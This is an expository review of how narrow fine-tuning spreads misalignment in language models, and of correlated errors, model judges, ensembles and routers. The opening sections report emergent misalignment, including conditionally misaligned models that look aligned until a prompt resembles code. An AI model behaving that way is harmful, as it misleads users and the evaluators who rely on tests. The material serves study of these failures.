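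Training a model on bad advice can have a similar effect to training it on insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of bad advice caused broad misalignment, and good advice in the same fields did not. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. This is a worry for anyone who fine-tunes a specialist model, because people reviewing the training data are most likely to miss subtle errors.

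### Why the lesson spreads

Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to a change in the model's character. They broke the model's internal activity down into features and found one associated with toxic characters. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned versions. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering similar features in four open models raised misalignment to as much as 62%. It traces these features to stories about villains in the models' original training text. On this account, training a model on bad advice about cars makes it act more like someone who gives bad advice, so it also gives bad advice about money.

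Nadaf tested the idea in a model with 14 billion parameters. He identified a small group of internal directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one, and blocked them throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. However, with those directions blocked, the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that the broad effect can be removed without removing the narrow one.

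Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that fine-tuning changes the model's character. They measured the distance between the original model's internal representations of the training data and of several hundred test questions. The further a question was from the data, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset. Training examples with the same content also caused about half as much misalignment, on average, when written as code instead of advice. If fine-tuning simply gave the model a harmful character, neither distance nor format should matter so much.

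They also compared the internal directions that separate good answers from bad ones in different fine-tuned models. The directions in the medical-advice and financial-advice models were similar (a cosine of 0.77, where 1 means identical), but those in the medical-advice and insecure-code models were unrelated (−0.04). *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found more similarity in the models' attention heads. Three of the five heads most associated with misalignment were in the same places in every fine-tuned model it studied.

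*Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises evidence for another explanation, that a broad tendency to misbehave fits the training data with a lower loss, and more stably, than a rule limited to one subject. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead describes the effect as the erosion of earlier safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned deteriorated more, which gives this second explanation some support, but such models may just be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

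The distance result is the most useful one for the company's assistant. If it holds generally, a model tuned on bad legal advice is more likely to give bad advice about travel insurance than to add up a ledger wrongly. The error spreads most easily to tasks the model represents similarly, which may not be the tasks that a person would find similar.

Errors can spread from one kind of task to another in ways that are hard to predict. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, changed 24 traits one at a time in three models and measured the effect on the other traits. The average unintended change was about a quarter as large as the intended one. Training for cooperation, for example, made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests. When Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the side effects of supervised fine-tuning, its forecasts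 correlated with the results at only about 0.35.

Developers can often prevent or reverse the misalignment that narrow training causes. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned the narrow task before they became misaligned. In five of seven affected runs, stopping training early avoided misalignment and kept at least 90% of the new skill. This failed for reckless medical advice, where the training task overlapped with the test for misalignment. Wang and colleagues realigned a model trained on insecure code by training it further on about 200 harmless examples, so good behaviour can also spread from narrow training. But a model that passes the usual tests may still be misaligned. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes versions of GPT-4.1, trained on a mixture of insecure code and harmless examples, that looked aligned until the prompt resembled a programming task.

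### Mixture-of-experts layers

If shared weights let errors spread, separate weights might contain them. Mixture-of-experts models already have some separation. In an ordinary transformer layer, every token (a word or part of a word) passes through the same block of weights. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that block with several smaller networks, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, sends the token to the $k$ with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs:

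$$y=\sum_{i\in\text{top }k}p_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers that represents the token, $E_i$ is an expert and $p_i$ is the weight that the router gives it. Mixtral, an open model, has eight experts in each layer and uses two for each token. Each layer has its own router, which makes a new selection. The attention layers, which let tokens exchange information, are the same whichever experts the routers select.

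Despite the name "expert", the routing mostly doesn't assign each expert a subject such as law or bookkeeping. Researchers who examined Mixtral in 2024 found that its routing followed syntax more closely than topic. *RouterInterp* (2026) repeats their analysis on a newer model. It compares the share of an expert's tokens that comes from one source, such as scientific papers, with that source's share of all the text. For a few experts, some sources were strongly overrepresented, but in most comparisons the expert's share was close to the overall share or below it. One possible reason is that each expert covers many small, unrelated topics scattered across the sources.

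Some specialisation appears at the finer level of individual neurons inside the experts. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) finds that neurons tied to a single subject are concentrated in certain experts, in every subject and layer studied, though the same experts also handle other subjects. Whether experts appear specialised also depends on what counts as a subject. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) derives its subjects from clusters in the model's own vocabulary instead of using human categories.

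Either way, a mixture of experts gives the company little protection. The same attention layers, and probably some of the same experts, process both the ledger and the contract, and one training run shaped all of them. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B are both mixtures of experts, and they are the two open models in which Schreiber and Goldstein consistently found emergent misalignment.

### Separate adapters for separate subjects

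Adapters divide the weights more cleanly. The most common kind, LoRA, leaves the original weights $W$ fixed and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product is added to them:

$$W'=W+cBA$$

where $c$ is a fixed scaling factor. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, an adapter of rank 32 has about 262,000 trainable numbers, or 1.6% of the original 16.8 million. The company could train one adapter for contracts and another for travel, and switch between them.

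With the contract adapter switched off, the model is exactly what it was before, so training on contracts can't damage its ability to read a ledger. This is an advantage over repeatedly fine-tuning the shared weights. But an adapter contains a fault only if the system switches the adapter off at the right time. Most of the emergent-misalignment experiments on open models described here trained adapters, and Domingues and colleagues note that others have produced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter. If the contract adapter stays on while the assistant books a flight, its faults can affect the booking.

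Adding a subject this way avoids forgetting, but the system must then recognise which adapter a task needs. Bell and colleagues distinguish tests in which the system is told which task it faces from harder ones in which it has to work this out, and say that real use resembles the harder ones. For example, a message about a flight's cancellation terms could belong to either adapter. Separately trained adapters also can't learn from each other's examples, in the way that maths examples helped with science in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. Every adapter also inherits any error in the original weights, such as the misread date.

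Developers can avoid choosing between adapters by merging them into one model after training. Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on each task separately, then added the changes together. The merged model performed as well as the single-task models. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) found that models lost less performance in merging when reinforcement learning had used both successful and failed answers than when it had used only successful ones. Separate training may also limit the spread of bad behaviour. In Nadaf's model, spreading a fixed amount of bad advice over four subjects in one training run caused more misalignment than would be expected from merging separately trained updates.

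Even fully separate models can pick up the same side effects if developers train them the same way. When Hunter and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to change a trait, the side effects in one model correlated at 0.71 with those in the other two. Two of the three were versions of the same Qwen model, which probably raised the correlation, but the third came from a different developer and is more than ten times as large.

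## Whether different models make the same mistakes

A company that uses models from three developers to find dates in its contracts, and accepts the date most of them report, is relying on the models to make different mistakes. The models may misread the same contracts, and they may also report the same wrong date. Three different wrong dates would alert someone to the problem, but if two models report the same wrong date, the company will accept it.

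Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, write the two parts as a product. Of the questions that at least one of two models gets wrong, the share on which both give the same wrong answer is

$$P(\text{both wrong}\mid\text{at least one wrong})\times P(\text{same answer}\mid\text{both wrong})$$

The two contract readers described earlier each err on 10% of contracts, with an error correlation of 0.5. Both are wrong on 5.5% of contracts and at least one is wrong on 14.5%, so the first factor, the share of misread contracts that both get wrong, is 0.38. If they report the same date in 60% of their joint misreadings, the product of the two factors is 0.23. If their errors were independent and the 60% stayed the same, the product would be 0.03. Many studies measure only one of the two factors, so their figures are hard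 to compare.

### Agreement when both models are wrong

The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), measures the second factor using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. Stanford's HELM leaderboard covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, and the Hugging Face leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong answer.

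They left out the other questions because two models always agree when both are right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions, even if their mistakes are unrelated. On HELM, where each question has three wrong options, two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. The average pair matched 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, so the chance rate there is lower, at 12.7%, and the average pair matched 42.3% of the time. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM exceeded the chance rate.

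Choosing models from different developers removes only part of this agreement. In a regression on the Hugging Face data, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement rate and a shared base architecture added 7.6. The rate was 5.0 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On HELM, the same difference in accuracy added 13.5 points, while a shared developer added only 2.2. Some pairs agreed for no obvious reason. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

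Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that covers all questions and corrects for accuracy. It also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so a model that barely prefers A differs from one that is certain of A. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models' answers match and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the value expected from independent models of the same accuracy, the similarity is

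$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

If two models are each 80% accurate on four-option questions and their answers are independent, their expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ is $0.8^2+0.2^2/3\approx0.65$. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, $\kappa_p$ is about 0.42. $\kappa_p$ is 0 for independent models and 1 for identical, fully confident ones.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. On both benchmarks, the models' mistakes were clearly more similar in the more accurate groups. This trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Using a different architecture, Mamba, did not seem to make the mistakes much less similar.

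More recent models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better, using 400 pairs for which the preferred response was known. The models were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Five much smaller open models were right about 66% of the time, and the correlation among their errors was only 0.20. The correlation between the small models' errors and those of six leading models was 0.07.

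### Forecasts and rough estimates

Multiple-choice questions limit models to a short list of answers, so it is useful to check whether they also share mistakes when they answer with numbers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models that are now old, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to forecast the probability of "yes" for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error was the forecast probability minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 across the three pairs, with a mean of 0.77. The mean was 0.78 when questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training were excluded.

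Spiro concludes that the models amount to a single oracle with some noise, and contrasts them with human forecasters, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. But an error is the difference between a forecast and the outcome, and the outcome of a question is the same for every model, which raises the correlation whatever they forecast. Two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors. If half the events happened and the two chose unrelated numbers with a standard deviation of 20 points, the correlation would still be about 0.86. The human range also comes from earlier research on other questions. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 points on average, which is better evidence of a shared mistake.

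Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, studied Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate roughly. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and measured errors in powers of ten. For each model, they separated the average error on each question from the scatter between its attempts at that question. The average error accounted for a median of 91% of the variance.

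That leaves very little for averaging to remove. If the errors of $N$ attempts have correlation $\rho$, their average is worth

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent attempts. With $N=30$ and $\rho=0.906$, this is 1.10. Teams of 30 copies of one model reduced a single copy's error by a median of 1.7% and at most 5.4%. If the attempts had been independent and unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74–79%.

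All 15 models also erred in the same direction, overestimating small quantities and underestimating large ones, which pulled their answers towards roughly a million. These errors are calculated from the true value, just as Spiro's are calculated from the outcome, but Fortuna and Bertalanič removed the part that rose or fell steadily with the true value. The models' average errors on each question still had correlations of 0.60 to 0.69 with one another. Teams that mixed five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams that each used only one of those models, but did no better than the best model's team. All the models ran with their reasoning modes off, so stronger reasoning models might behave differently.

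### Bad answer keys and tempting options

Faults in a benchmark can make models look more alike than they are. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes three kinds of invalid question: those with ambiguous wording, those with a wrong answer key, and those graded incorrectly, for example when "4.00" is rejected because the key is "4". If the key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer is marked as making the same mistake. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that later benchmarks often inherit such faults from earlier ones, including MMLU-Pro, which Goel and colleagues used.

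Even a few wrong answers in the key can greatly affect the results for accurate models. Suppose two models err independently on four-option questions and spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. The table shows what happens if the key marks a wrong option as correct on 3% of questions.

| Measure | No bad keys | 3% bad keys, models 50% accurate | 3% bad keys, models 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
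| Same answer when both are marked wrong | 33% | 34% | 73% |
| Similarity, κp | 0 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Pairwise error correlation | 0 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

Accurate models make few real mistakes, so when two of them both appear to get a question wrong, the answer key is usually incorrect. Incorrect answer keys could be part of the reason that more accurate models reportedly make more similar mistakes.

Wrong labels could also explain much of what Hossain and colleagues found. If 4% of pairs had the wrong response marked as preferred, two judges who independently misjudged 4% of pairs would each appear to be about 92% accurate, and their errors would have a correlation of 0.46. The correlation between one of these judges' errors and those of a judge who misjudged 35% of pairs would be 0.08, close to the 0.07 that Hossain and colleagues measured. They tested whether bad labels mattered by flipping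 up to 10% of the labels at random, which barely changed the correlation. But they ran that test on the small models, which make so many real mistakes that the effect of bad labels is hard to detect. Nobody has shown that 4% of these labels are wrong, and bad labels alone would give the small models a correlation of only about 0.01, far below the 0.20 observed.

In the Fermi study, an audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong. Removing them changed the average error that the models shared on each question by only 5.3%, so wrong reference answers weren't the main cause of the shared error.

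A tempting wrong option can also raise agreement. If three quarters of all mistakes on a four-option question go to one option and the rest split evenly, two independent models that both get it wrong will choose the same option $0.75^2+2\times0.125^2\approx59\%$ of the time, almost exactly the HELM average. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Sometimes models favor an option only because of its position. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) rotated the options for 24 models and found a pattern that followed the letter instead of the answer, though it came mainly from one very small model.

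*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) therefore rejects a flat chance rate of one third and uses a baseline that accounts for each model's tendency to choose some wrong answers over others. Tieman and Markou go further and use the other models in their study to estimate how likely models are to choose each wrong answer to a question. These corrections show whether two models are more alike than models in general. They don't make voting among models any safer, because a wrong answer that every model is likely to choose will still tend to win, whatever makes them choose it.

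Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, describe a check that needs no answer key. They ask two models to judge a claim and its opposite separately, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses any error that leaves each model's answers consistent with each other. If two models reading a contract both misread 4 March, written 04/03, as 3 April, each will accept that the deadline is in April and reject that it is in March.

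### Why models share real mistakes

The usual explanation for shared mistakes is that developers train on much of the same public text. Spiro offers some indirect evidence for this. Before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters were most biased on largely the same subjects as the models, with a correlation of 0.87, which suggests that the models learned human biases. But the comparison covers only five subjects, and both sets of errors are again calculated from the same outcomes.

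Goel and colleagues also cite evidence that models' internal representations become more similar as the models improve. Gorbett and colleagues tested whether reading those representations would reveal more independence than reading the models' answers. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell true claims from false ones using the activity inside 15 open models. The probes were more accurate than the models' written answers, but their errors were at least as correlated, at 0.28 compared with 0.25. A company therefore can't expect to get independent judgments from two similar models by reading their internal activity instead of their answers.

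Eckhardt and Lee showed that even programs written in isolation make correlated errors, because some questions are harder than others. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this explanation on nine models from seven families, using 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had labelled each question, and the paper used their disagreement to measure difficulty. The models' majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% for simulated independent judges with the same kinds of error. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of this gap, or 13.5% when measured on a finer scale. These figures probably understate the effect of difficulty, because the questions that divide people may not be the ones that are hard for models.

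Training for preferred responses doesn't seem to explain the similarity. When Hossain and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three small models for preferred responses, the models' average error correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. Step-by-step reasoning may contribute more. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in models without changing their weights. In all ten comparisons, wrong answers from separate attempts by the same model matched more often with reasoning on. This may partly explain why better models agree more on their mistakes, but the experiment didn't compare different models with each other.

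### Models judging models

Shared mistakes distort scores when one model grades another. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of questions and marks an answer correct if it matches its own. Suppose also that when the judge and the model it grades are both wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time. A weaker model is right on 60% of questions, all of which the judge also gets right. Both are wrong on 20%, so the weaker model scores $60+12=72\%$. A stronger model is right on 90%, including every question that the judge gets right. Both are wrong on 10%, so it scores $80+6=86\%$, which is below its true accuracy because the judge rejects its right answers to questions the judge got wrong. The measured gap between the two models is 14 points, while the true gap is 30. Kim, Garg and colleagues found this pattern when they used leading models' answers in place of the answer key, and scores were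 often inflated most for models from the judge's own developer.

Excluding models from the judge's own developer doesn't remove the problem. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' written answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was ten points more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. Across all the judges, models more similar to the judge got higher scores, with an average correlation of 0.84. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65. This doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher scores, but it is a reason to check the judge against a sample of human labels when comparing models.

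### Many firms, one model

*Algorithmic monoculture* occurs when many organisations make decisions with the same algorithm, so they all repeat its mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated this in hiring. They had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions and compared some of the ratings with human ones. The errors of two typical models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65.

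In the first simulation, each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest for the same job. If all firms use one model, they interview the same people and 75% of applicants get no interviews. If 20 firms rank applicants independently at random, $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3%, get no interviews. When each firm picked one of the 20 models at random, about 20% got no interviews. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates, so the figure doesn't measure how many people the models wrongly excluded.

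The effects were different when each firm had one job to fill and each applicant could accept only one. Sharing a single model was worst for the firms, because it made the best candidates less likely to be hired. But it was best for the applicants who found jobs, because the same people received several offers and could choose the firm they preferred, while the number of jobs stayed the same. Firms did best when each used one of the latest models, because these were more accurate, even though they were also more alike than randomly chosen models.

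### Choosing models that differ

Gorbett and colleagues explain why diversity often gains so little. If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, they both accept the same false claim with probability

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

In one of their tests, choosing the second model from a different family lowered the correlation between the two models' errors, $\rho$, from 0.36 to 0.26. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, this reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. If the model from the other family accepts 25%, the share is 9.5%, and most of the reduction is lost. In their data, pairs from different families shared slightly fewer errors than pairs from the same family by one method (8.9% against 9.8%) and slightly more by another (8.9% against 8.4%).

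Hossain and colleagues found the same trade-off. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone.

A designer would do better with a way to find models that are equally accurate but fail differently. Tieman and Markou propose one based on file compression. If $C(x)$ is the compressed size of one model's response, $C(y)$ that of another's, and $C(xy)$ the size of both compressed together, the distance between them is

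$$\frac{C(xy)-\min\{C(x),C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x),C(y)\}}$$

Responses of 400 and 500 bytes that compress to 700 bytes together have a distance of 0.6. Similar responses compress better together, so they have a smaller distance. Tieman and Markou then shuffle the bytes in each response and repeat the calculation, which shows how much of the distance comes from length and the mix of characters. They call the remainder *inferred generative-process diversity*, because it reflects how a model orders and structures its text.

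They measured this for 38 models on 100 open-ended prompts, then tested whether it predicted shared wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. More diverse pairs of models shared fewer mistakes on all ten, with an average correlation of −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and differences in meaning. Differences in meaning didn't predict fewer shared mistakes once they controlled for the new measure. Groups of five models chosen for this diversity gave about 10% fewer wrong majority answers than equally accurate groups (11.4 per 100 questions, compared with 12.7).

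The effect is modest, and it was weaker with some common compression programs and with better measures of meaning. The name also overstates what the method does, which is to compare patterns in text, not observe how a model reaches an answer. The method's practical advantage is that a company could use it to choose among contract readers without first labelling any contracts.

### Copies with different roles or temperatures

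Making copies of one model err differently would be cheaper than using different models. Designers usually try this by giving each copy a role or by raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random. Coburn, Sanner and Silver (2026) tried both on medical cases in *Social Chain of Thought*. They report that different specialist roles made the copies' errors less correlated, but acknowledge that sharing one underlying model remains a problem. Changing the temperature had little effect on their results. In Hossain and colleagues' test, judges with different prompt styles were just as correlated as judges with the same one. This fits Nogueira and colleagues' finding that prompts hardly mattered when programs voted.

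Raising a model's temperature can make its answers vary much more without making their average much more accurate. In the Fermi study, raising it from 0.4 to 1.0 spread the answers more than four times as widely around the same wrong value, but changed the error of teams of ten by only about 1%. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, found something similar in repeated answers from GPT-4.1. On a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, the model's preference for particular wrong options was enough to reproduce 81–93% of the agreement among its answers when the majority was wrong. On open-ended maths problems, the share was 59–78%.

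Roles can still help when the task is to list possible answers rather than vote on one. Coburn and colleagues had five "specialists" propose diagnoses, debate them and rank the results. The share of correct diagnoses that made the final list rose by 4 to 12 percentage points for every model except the smallest, whose share fell. With Qwen-2.5-32B, 35 repeated attempts by a single agent did not match the team. A correct diagnosis can make the list when only one specialist thinks of it, so a team can find more of them even if its members make many of the same mistakes.

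## How much routing and voting can recover

A longer list of possible diagnoses helps only if a doctor or a program can pick the right one from it. The small company has the same problem with its three contract readers. A good selector could find the right deadline if at least one of them reports it, but not if all three are wrong. The co-failure rate, written β, is the share of questions that every system in a pool gets wrong. It limits the accuracy of any method that returns one member's answer, including routers, votes, and cascades. Cascades run a cheap model first and switch to a stronger one when the cheap model's confidence seems low.

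### The ceiling

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, states the limit as

$$\text{accuracy}\le 1-\beta$$

The limit holds because any answer taken from one of the models is wrong on a question that they all get wrong. A perfect router, which finds a right answer whenever the pool contains one, reaches the limit. Its gain over the best single model is that model's error rate minus β, the share of questions that every model gets wrong. If the company's best reader misreads 10% of contracts and all three readers misread the same 4%, no router or vote can gain more than 6 percentage points.

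The limit comes from older work on combining classifiers. Chen turns it into a cheap test that a company can run before building a router. The company grades every model on the same sample, counts the joint failures and calculates the largest gain the count allows. A small sample gives a loose limit. With four joint failures in 100 contracts, the company can be 95% confident only that β is at least about 1.4%, so a gain of up to 8.6 points remains possible.

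The ceiling doesn't apply to methods that produce a new answer. If one estimate of a travel cost is £10 too high and another is £10 too low, their average is correct. A model that reads several solutions and writes its own can also be right when all of them are wrong.

### Why pairwise correlation can't give the ceiling

Designers usually judge a pool by the correlation between pairs of models. Error rates and pairwise correlations determine β for two models, but not for three or more. Chen shows this with three systems that are each wrong half the time. Errors are independent within every pair, so both systems in a pair are wrong on a quarter of the questions. The table compares three ways this can happen, and its last column assumes true-or-false questions.

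| Error pattern | What happens | β | Ceiling | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even parity | None or exactly two are wrong | 0 | 100% | 25% |
| Fully independent | All eight combinations are equally common | 1/8 | 87.5% | 50% |
| Odd parity | Exactly one or all three are wrong | 1/4 | 75% | 75% |

With even parity, four outcomes are equally common: no system errs, A and B err, A and C err, or B and C err. Each system errs in two of the four and each pair errs together in one, as they would if errors were independent, but the three systems never all err at once. With odd parity, the four equally common outcomes are that A errs alone, B errs alone, C errs alone, or all three err. The error rates for each system and each pair are the same as with even parity.

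The pool with even parity would be the most accurate with a perfect router, but it is the least accurate with a majority vote. A perfect router would always be right, while the majority is right only when no member of the pool errs. The company can therefore use β to determine how much a perfect selector could recover, but not to predict how well a vote will do.

### Joint failures among 67 models

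Chen measured β on a pool of 67 models from 21 providers. The models ranged from leading ones of mid-2026, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to small open ones. Some tests covered fewer models.

| Test | Models | Questions | All models wrong | β | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, competition maths | 67 | 330 | 17 | 0.052 | 0.030–0.081 |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 5 | 0.079 | 0.026–0.176 |
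| GPQA science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | 0 | 0–0.03 |
| GPQA science, free response | 18 | 79 | 10 | 0.127 | 0.062–0.220 |

A perfect router would have raised accuracy from 83.6% to 94.8% on the maths problems, from 82.5% to 92.1% on the programming problems and from 84.6% to 100% on the multiple-choice science questions.

The counts are so small that a few wrong answer keys would matter. If five of the 17 maths problems had wrong keys, β would fall from 5.2% to 3.6%. Chen guarded against this in the programming problems by keeping only those whose accepted solution passed the tests used on the models' programs. The free-response figure depends on a panel of five language models, which graded answers by majority vote. β was 3.8% when one judge's approval was enough and 24.1% when all five had to approve.

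Chen concludes that the format of a question matters more than its subject, because the same science questions produced joint failures only when the models had to write their own answers. Guessing explains at least part of this. If 18 models guess at random among four options, they will all miss only about one question in 180. The models may have been no better able to solve the questions in the multiple-choice format, with a few picking the right letter by luck. The perfect router's score includes those lucky guesses, but no real router could predict which model will guess correctly. The perfect router's 15-point gain on multiple-choice GPQA is therefore probably well above what any real router could achieve.

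The pairwise figures also underestimated joint failure in practice. Chen used a standard statistical model in which each AI model has a hidden score on each question and answers wrongly when that score is too low. The scores are correlated because some questions are hard for all the models. On MATH-500 the average correlation was 0.78, which predicts a β of 0.021. The observed β was 2.5 times as high, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 3.4. Fitting a separate correlation to every pair raised the prediction only to 0.023.

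A small set of questions that defeat every model would explain the difference. Suppose a share $\pi$ of questions defeats them all, and each model independently misses a share $a$ of the rest. Then $m$ models all fail with probability

$$\beta=\pi+(1-\pi)a^m$$

With $\pi=5\%$ and $a=20\%$, two models both fail on 8.8% of questions, and ten models all fail on almost exactly 5%. Adding more models can't lower β below π. In the hidden-score model, however, β keeps falling towards zero as the pool grows, so its predictions get worse for larger pools. In Chen's data, the observed rate matched that model's prediction for a pool of two and exceeded it by more and more as the pool grew.

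In an earlier version of the analysis, Chen mistakenly used 0.53, the correlation between the models' right-or-wrong records, instead of 0.78. This made the observed rate look 32 times the predicted rate.

### Why large pools stop improving

Turkmen and colleagues report that the same hidden-score model fits well for 12 models answering medical questions. Its simulated errors closely matched how often several of the 12 were wrong at once. The two findings may be compatible, because the underestimate is smaller for 12 models than for 67, and the medical questions were true or false, so random guessing would be right about half the time.

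Their error floor, mentioned earlier, follows from splitting each model's score into two parts:

$$Z_j=\sqrt r\,U+\sqrt{1-r}\,\xi_j$$

Here $U$ is how easy the question is for all the models, $\xi_j$ is model $j$'s own luck, and $r$ is the correlation between scores. Write $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution. A model with error rate $\varepsilon$ is wrong when $Z_j$ falls below $\Phi^{-1}(\varepsilon)$. With enough models the individual luck averages out, so the majority is wrong exactly when $\sqrt r\,U$ is below that threshold. The probability of this is

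$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\varepsilon)}{\sqrt r}\right)$$

For models that err 10% of the time, the error floor rises from 3.5% at $r=0.5$ to 7.3% at $r=0.78$. Turkmen and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the answers can get below this floor. If some questions are too hard for every model, as Chen's results suggest, the real floor is even higher.

Real pools stopped improving early and gained little over the best single model. Turkmen and colleagues built each pool by repeatedly adding the model whose answers provided the most new information about the truth. On the medical questions, the best pool had five models from four developers and an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 16.9% for the best single model and 17.0% for the five most accurate models. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the best pool had six models and an error rate of 14.1%, compared with 15.0% for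 the best single model.

Larger pools did worse, and with all 13 models the error rate on MMLU rose to 17.1%. The cause was too little data, not the theoretical floor. The method learned from past data which answer to trust for each pattern of votes, but 13 models can produce 8,192 patterns, and there were only 8,000 examples to learn from.

### What trained routers gained

A router can approach the ceiling only if it can predict from a question which model will answer it correctly. The 67-model tests had no record of the prompts, so they couldn't be used to train a router. Chen instead tested four routers on a smaller pool of 15 models and a mix of fairly easy benchmarks. The best single model in this pool, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 92.3% of the time, and a perfect router would have reached 96.7%.

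The trained routers captured almost none of those 4.4 points:

- A simple classifier that used the words in the question and its subject captured 9% of the possible gain.
- A stronger predictor of each model's accuracy did slightly worse than using the best model every time.
- A classifier trained to name the best model directly lost more than a perfect router would have gained.
- GPT-5 mini, given a description of each model's strengths, sent every question to the best single model and so gained nothing.

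Chen attributes this to the questions containing little information about which model will be right when the leading models disagree. That may be true, but the test was too small to establish it. Of the 480 questions, Opus 4.8 missed about 37, and every model missed 16 of those. That left about 21 questions on which another model would have been a better choice, too few to learn much from. The 95% interval for the share of the possible gain captured by the simple classifier runs from −67% to 50%.

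Cascades have an advantage because they route each question using an attempted answer. Chen sampled five answers from the cheap model GPT-5 nano and passed the question to the expensive Opus 4.8 when the answers disagreed too much. At the same cost, this was 11.4 points more accurate than passing questions to Opus at random. The cascade mainly saved money, since it called Opus only when GPT-5 nano seemed likely to be wrong.

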